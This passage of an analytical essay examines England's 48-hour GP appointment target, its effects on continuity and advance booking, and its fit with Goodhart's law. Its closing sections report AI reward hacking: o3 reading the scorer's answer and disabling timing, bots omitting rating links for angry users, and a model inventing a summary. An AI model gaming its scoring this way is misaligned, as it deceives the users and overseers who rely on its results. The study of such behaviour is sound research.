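Both groups had meanwhile begun offering considerably more appointments and seeing more patients. The research summary says the access targets were "probably" the reason, since the increase was much the same with or without Advanced Access. This counts against Laurance's argument that GPs had cut waits by working differently, without putting on extra surgeries. GPs at Advanced Access practices also told the researchers that more people were coming with problems that might have cleared up during a longer wait, which fits Peter Holden's complaint about sore throats. The summary leaves open whether faster access improved patients' health.

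The bonus probably improved access, but the evidence cannot support a firmer conclusion. The contract that introduced it also changed much else about how practices earned their money, and the number of GPs was already rising. Because these changes reached every practice in England at roughly the same time, no study could compare practices that had the target with those that had only the money. The sharp improvement between the 2004 and 2005 surveys could be due to the bonus or to the rest of the contract. Some of the bonus evidently paid for nothing new. All 59 practices in Meade and Brown's area received the access payment, but 24 of the 56 that replied had not changed their appointment systems.

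### Seeing the same doctor

Many doctors feared that patients rushing for the first free slot would lose continuity of care. Salisbury and colleagues examined the records of 114,675 consultations and found no difference in continuity between practices with and without Advanced Access. But a smaller study by Gill and Freeman (2007), which compared one Advanced Access practice with two others, found that the Advanced Access practice's limits on advance booking made it harder for patients to see the GP they preferred, especially if they had a chronic condition.

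In *Access or continuity*, a systematic review of 56 papers, Goff, Hindi and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two studies may disagree because of their scale. This is plausible, because a study with only one Advanced Access practice can't distinguish the effects of the system from the peculiarities of that practice. The studies also used different measures. Gill and Freeman asked whether patients had seen the doctor they wanted, while Salisbury and colleagues counted how often patients went back to the same one. A patient who wants Dr Smith but always sees Dr Jones would have perfect continuity in the records without ever seeing the doctor they wanted.

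The interviews in the Bristol evaluation suggest another reason why the records showed no difference in continuity. Patients at Advanced Access practices would accept an unfamiliar doctor to avoid having to ring again the next day, while patients at the other practices sometimes did so to avoid the long wait for their own doctor. Both groups may therefore have lost roughly the same amount of continuity.

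None of this rules out harm from the target itself. If it had reduced continuity equally in every practice, a comparison between two groups of practices would not detect the effect. Following practices from before the incentive to after it would be a better test. *Patient experience of access to primary care* refers to a reduction in continuity and says that restrictions on advance booking "may have been one factor". But even a fall that began in 2004 would be hard to attribute to those restrictions, because the rest of the contract began then too. Goff and colleagues describe a two-decade decline in continuity in British general practice. It continued for many years after the target ended in 2010, so something else must have caused at least part of it.

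The review's main conclusion is that faster access need not reduce continuity. Goff and colleagues argue that continuity depends most on whether patients can choose whom they see, and that quick access reduces it mainly when practices restrict that choice, for example by stopping people from booking ahead with a named doctor. This seems right, and it suggests that refusing advance bookings was more likely to cause harm than promising fast appointments. But the evidence is uneven. Goff and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the studies, which come from very different health systems, and they describe Advanced Access as a policy of offering appointments within 48 hours, which conflates it with the target.

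### Who lost from the restrictions

For most patients who filled in Salisbury and colleagues' questionnaire, the priority was coming on a day of their choice rather than being seen quickly. Seven in ten had had their problem for at least a few weeks. Advanced Access patients were no more likely than others to get their chosen day, and they were less likely to have been able to book in advance.

The same team asked 1,200 patients to choose between imaginary appointments, such as one with any doctor tomorrow and one with their own doctor next week, and used the answers to estimate how long patients would wait for each feature. For a new problem that did not worry them much, patients would wait an extra 3.5 days to see the doctor of their choice. For a continuing problem that did worry them, they would wait an extra five days. They would wait a little over two days for a convenient time of day.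 So a patient with a long-term illness who had to give up their own doctor to be seen within 48 hours was, on average, worse off by their own preferences. The choices were hypothetical and the patients came from eight practices, but the differences are large.

In the 2007/08 survey, younger people and workers who could not take time off to see a GP had the most trouble booking ahead. Among those who had tried, 70 per cent of people under 35 and 61 per cent of these workers had succeeded, compared with 85 per cent of people aged 75 and over. People caring for someone with a long-term health problem did about as well as everyone else (75 per cent against 76). Those whose own long-term condition made daily life difficult did slightly better than average, but only because they tended to be older and to see the doctor more often, both of which go with more favourable answers. After adjustment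 for such differences, their odds of being able to book ahead were about 17 per cent lower than other people's.

Age groups may also differ in how readily they complain, a caveat included in the analysis. Practices were by then earning money for advance booking, so the figures may understate how hard these groups had found it to book ahead in 2004.

Surveys of people who have recently seen a doctor miss those who gave up on getting an appointment. Salisbury and colleagues therefore wrote to patients who had not consulted anyone at their practice for a year, and 735 of 1,564 replied. Patients of Advanced Access practices were significantly more likely to say they had not tried to get an appointment because they believed they could not book in advance. Since they had never rung the practice, they could not appear in its appointment diary or in the figures it gave its trust.

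## How well the case illustrates Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Writers on statistics, management and health policy have continued to cite the case, mostly as a short lesson about targets. The mathematician Hannah Fry described it in *What Data Can't Do*, a 2021 New Yorker essay that the Association for Psychological Science excerpted on its website. Gurteen (2009) called the target a "prime example" of one that backfired in *Dave Snowden on the seven errors of government*, a post on a knowledge-management blog. The Health Foundation discussed it again in 2019, when Labour was again talking about waits for GPs. The Nuffield Trust's *The next government should be wary of promising top down targets* advised against any blanket time limit for GP appointments, arguing that clinicians should judge how urgent each patient is.

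In Fry's version, a government of "bright technocrats" sets a sensible-looking target, and the audience knows about a problem that Blair and his government do not. That may be fair to Blair, but doctors and MPs had been warning health ministers about the problem for two years. This changes the lesson, because the health department knew about a side effect that Fry presents as one the people in charge could not see, and it went on rewarding quick access alone.

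AI researchers seem to have made little use of the case. For examples from human life, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses King Midas and a student who copies homework, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses teachers and cobras.

### Bevan and Hood's "reactive gamers"

The best-known academic use of the case rests on less evidence than one might expect. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied how the English health service responded to targets. They define gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies. They sort health care providers by motive:

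- "Saints" report their own failings.
- "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failings but don't fiddle the figures either.
- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity.
- "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

The paper uses the GP case as its example of reactive gamers. Its only evidence is the question to Blair, taken from a news report by Nicholas Timmins. It also wrongly states that primary care trusts, rather than practices, refused the bookings.

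Their evidence on ambulances and hospitals is much better. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target, and a graph of the times showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Diana Church's son also needed a follow-up appointment, so the mechanism is similar, but nobody has shown harm on that scale from the GP target. The eye clinic is therefore a better example of a target damaging care it does not cover.

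Bevan and Hood also explain why ministers could learn so little from a good score. A practice that reported success might have been doing everything the government wanted. Or it might have offered quick appointments at the expense of advance bookings, started each morning with an empty diary while most callers failed to get through, or given its trust false information. The official figure of 99.9 per cent is compatible with any mixture of these.

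### What Goodhart's law covers

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity" is likely to collapse when somebody leans on it to control events. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own wording is narrower because it concerns a relationship between two things that somebody has already observed. He was writing about British monetary policy, where the money supply had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity until the authorities tried to control the economy through it.

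The GP target arguably fits Goodhart's law. Ordinarily, if a practice can offer an appointment within two days, its appointments are probably easy to get. Once money depended on offering one that soon, practices could also do it by taking bookings only on the day. A short recorded wait was then a much weaker sign of how easily patients could see a doctor.

The case fits Goodhart's law imperfectly because nobody had observed, before the target, that practices' answers about access matched patients' experience. The department first surveyed practices about access in September 2001, 14 months after ministers announced the target. The earlier patient survey, from 1998, used a different question and different respondents. Without an earlier neutral measure, the "collapse" is an inference about how well practices' answers would have matched patients' experience if nothing had depended on them.

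Dan Davies raises a more basic objection in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He argues that the law concerns proxies, which policymakers target because they cannot directly observe what they care about. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Similarly, counting smallpox infections is a very good way to tell whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Davies accepts that people game targets of every kind, but he regards that as a wider problem than Goodhart's.

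Hospital waiting times give Davies some support. According to Bevan and Hood, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned admission by March 2003, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. None of those three countries had England's regime of published ratings and sanctions. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes Timmins as having "no doubt" that the regime worked. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody had systematically checked how much gaming affected the English figures. Still, patients want shorter waits for operations for their own sake, and targeting those waits probably did shorten them.

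Patients also value prompt GP appointments in themselves. If Davies is right, the main problem with the 48-hour target was that it left out practices' other duties.

### An incomplete objective

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) produced the classic model of this problem, in which an agent divides limited effort among several duties but is paid for only some of them. Suppose a practice, left to itself, holds 30 of its 40 daily slots for quick appointments and opens ten for booking ahead, because moving a slot in either direction would not help its patients. Now the government pays a bonus for each quick appointment. The bonus makes a thirty-first quick slot worth more to the practice, so it converts advance slots until the remaining ones are scarce enough, and therefore valuable enough, to outweigh the bonus. With a larger bonus, the practice converts more slots, and the extra quick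 appointments are real rather than misreported.

The real payment depended on meeting a standard, so a practice had no financial reason to move more slots than it needed to pass. The model also explains a reduction in advance bookings better than it explains a ban on them. A practice that still cared about patients who wanted to book ahead would normally keep at least a few slots for them, so a complete ban suggests another cause, such as a misreading of the target or a preference for a rule that receptionists could apply easily.

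One remedy is to pay for both duties, as the government later did. If one duty can't be measured well, another remedy is to pay less for the one that can. But Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will remove the distortion entirely. For example, a payment for advance booking would still leave out continuity of care.

The Independent made a similar point in 2005 when it compared targets to pressing on a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. OHE, a health economics research organisation, calls this effect "output distortion" and treats it as separate from gaming, whereas Bevan and Hood count it as a form of gaming. By OHE's usage, many of the GP practices that cut advance bookings were not gaming the target.

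The case involved both a bad measure and an incomplete objective. If the department had known exactly how long every patient who wanted a quick appointment had waited, a practice with a backlog that kept its diary empty and turned most callers away each morning would have failed. Its success in the real surveys was therefore due to a bad measure. But Diana Church would have been no better off with accurate data, because her son needed an appointment in a week's time and no measure of speed covers that. Davies's version of the law therefore does least to explain the complaint that made the case famous.

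The government explicitly promised speed in the NHS Plan, and a patient with a worrying new symptom wants to be seen quickly. This weakens the argument that ministers had wanted convenient access all along and used speed as a proxy for it. The 1998 survey gives that argument some support, because its question was about appointments within two days of the patient's preferred date.

AI researchers often use a looser version of the law, and this dispute hardly matters to that version. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes the law as the tendency of optimisation to amplify small differences between what people say they want and what they really want. Leaving something out of an objective creates such a difference. The case is therefore a good example of Goodhart's law in the sense AI researchers use, but a mediocre example in Goodhart's own sense.

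### Which variant fits best

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law:

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scorers partly selects lucky ones. A trust that happened to ring on a good morning would overrate the practice.
- **Extremal:** the relationship between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. Some patients prefer to wait, so a practice whose bookings *all* fall within 48 hours is probably turning some of them away.
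- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship. Their examples include a teacher who simply changes the test scores.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the relationship.

The adversarial variant fits best, in the form Manheim and Garrabrant call the "normal cobra effect". The name comes from a story, possibly a myth, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In their notation, slightly simplified, the regulator's incentive changes the agent's goal from G to G + M, where M is the regulator's measure. The agent then raises M by changing something the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant.

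For a practice, the goal (G) includes looking after patients, earning a living and getting through the day, and the metric (M) is the access score. The overlooked factor is how far ahead patients can book. When practices routinely took advance bookings, whether they had a free slot depended mostly on how many doctors they had and how many patients called. The bonus gave practices a reason to stop taking advance bookings.

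The fit isn't perfect. The bounty is supposed to have produced more cobras, whereas waits for GPs did get shorter for a time. And a practice that refused bookings only because it misread the target doesn't belong under any of the four headings, since the refusal didn't improve its score.

### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their main example involves reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to get a high score. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

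The GP case has the same parts:

| | GP appointments | Lego blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Ministers and officials | Researchers |
| Intended outcome | Patients see a GP soon, or later if they prefer | The red block sits on the blue one |
| Scored objective | A GP appointment available within two working days | Height of the red block's underside |
| Agent | A GP practice | A reinforcement-learning system |
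| Loophole | Keep the diary closed until the day | Flip the block |
| Harm | Patients ring repeatedly or give up | The blocks remain unstacked |
| Correction | Pay for advance booking as well, and ask patients | Score the block's orientation and position as well |

Krakovna and colleagues attribute behaviour like the arm's to a badly specified task rather than to the learning algorithm. That explanation only partly fits GPs. The Lego system was trained only to maximise its score, whereas practices had interests of their own that could encourage or discourage gaming. They wanted the bonus and a manageable workload, but they also had to face their patients. Michael Dixon's practice brought back advance booking because patients complained, even though the target had not changed.

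The omission was also unusually easy to repair. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that it is practically impossible to capture a developer's intentions fully in a formal objective. The GP case is weak evidence for this, since an MP had identified the omission by 2003 and Scotland set a separate target for booking ahead. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people might game a measure before adopting it. English officials did something like this when they told trusts to check that patients could book ahead, but they left the payment unchanged.

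### Models that know what the user wants

In 2020, the most obvious difference between a GP practice and an AI system was that the practice could understand what the government intended, which Nigel Crisp's letter to trusts had spelled out. The Lego system could not have understood any explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) still judged the language models it studied too weak to actively manipulate the measure used to score them.

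This difference had largely disappeared by 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). "Reward hacking" is roughly another name for specification gaming. In one test, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program instead searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so the program appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

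o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring code in the second set, although those tasks may also have been harder. Bevan and Hood made a similar point about managers, arguing that full details of how the government will measure performance almost invite gaming. They recommended some randomness in the checks.

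Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. In a small replication published by BlueDot Impact, o3 cheated in all ten runs when told not to, but in only three of ten when also warned that cheating would lead to disqualification. It's odd that the threat worked better, since disqualification would have had no consequences for the model. METR points out that models receive no reward during its evaluations either, and thinks they learned to cheat in training. A GP practice that refused advance bookings to protect its bonus had a much more direct motive.

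METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, paying more for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Still, a financial incentive evidently doesn't make everyone exploit a scoring rule, and many GP practices kept taking advance bookings.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests of models in eight settings, one of which is a closer parallel to turning patients away. In that setting, a customer-service bot had to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was angry. A bot that does this improves its rating by keeping unhappy people out of the count, much as people who couldn't get through were missing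 from a practice's diary. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32 to 170 per cent more often.

Some of their settings also resemble the position of a practice with too few doctors, because the model has no honest way to get full marks. In a data-entry task, one instruction file was empty, but the scoring code required an answer to every task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, invented a summary of a missing article. When the researchers told models that they could skip a task they couldn't solve, the rate of gaming in this setting fell to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for every other model. The equivalent option worked less well on coding problems with an impossible test. The 48-hour target gave practices little reason to admit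 a shortage of doctors.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success than METR with plain instructions, which reduced gaming in all but one of the models they tested. This may be because their instructions named the exact loophole, such as sharing the rating link selectively. They caution that designers usually won't know every loophole in advance. The NHS, however, knew about the loophole in its target and named it in its letter to trusts.

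Misunderstandings are hard to classify in AI as well. In one coding task, the model often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking but doubted whether it was really cheating. It excluded another task from its count because it couldn't tell whether models were breaking a rule strategically or had forgotten it. Ministers trying to work out why a practice was refusing bookings had much less evidence than METR, which had transcripts of what the models did.

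GP patients could notice that something was wrong and complain publicly. Bevan and Hood recommend more face-to-face scrutiny of this sort, and note that media criticism helped limit gaming even in the Soviet Union. Users can often catch AI models gaming their tasks too. METR found o3's shortcuts fairly easy to spot, because the model described them openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

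METR worries that if developers penalise every shortcut they detect, models will learn to hide them. After the NHS letter, GPs may likewise have hidden that they were refusing advance bookings, which may explain part of the fall in the number of practices that admitted it. METR suggests fixing the scoring rule instead of punishing the model that exploits it. The government eventually did this for GPs by paying for advance booking too.
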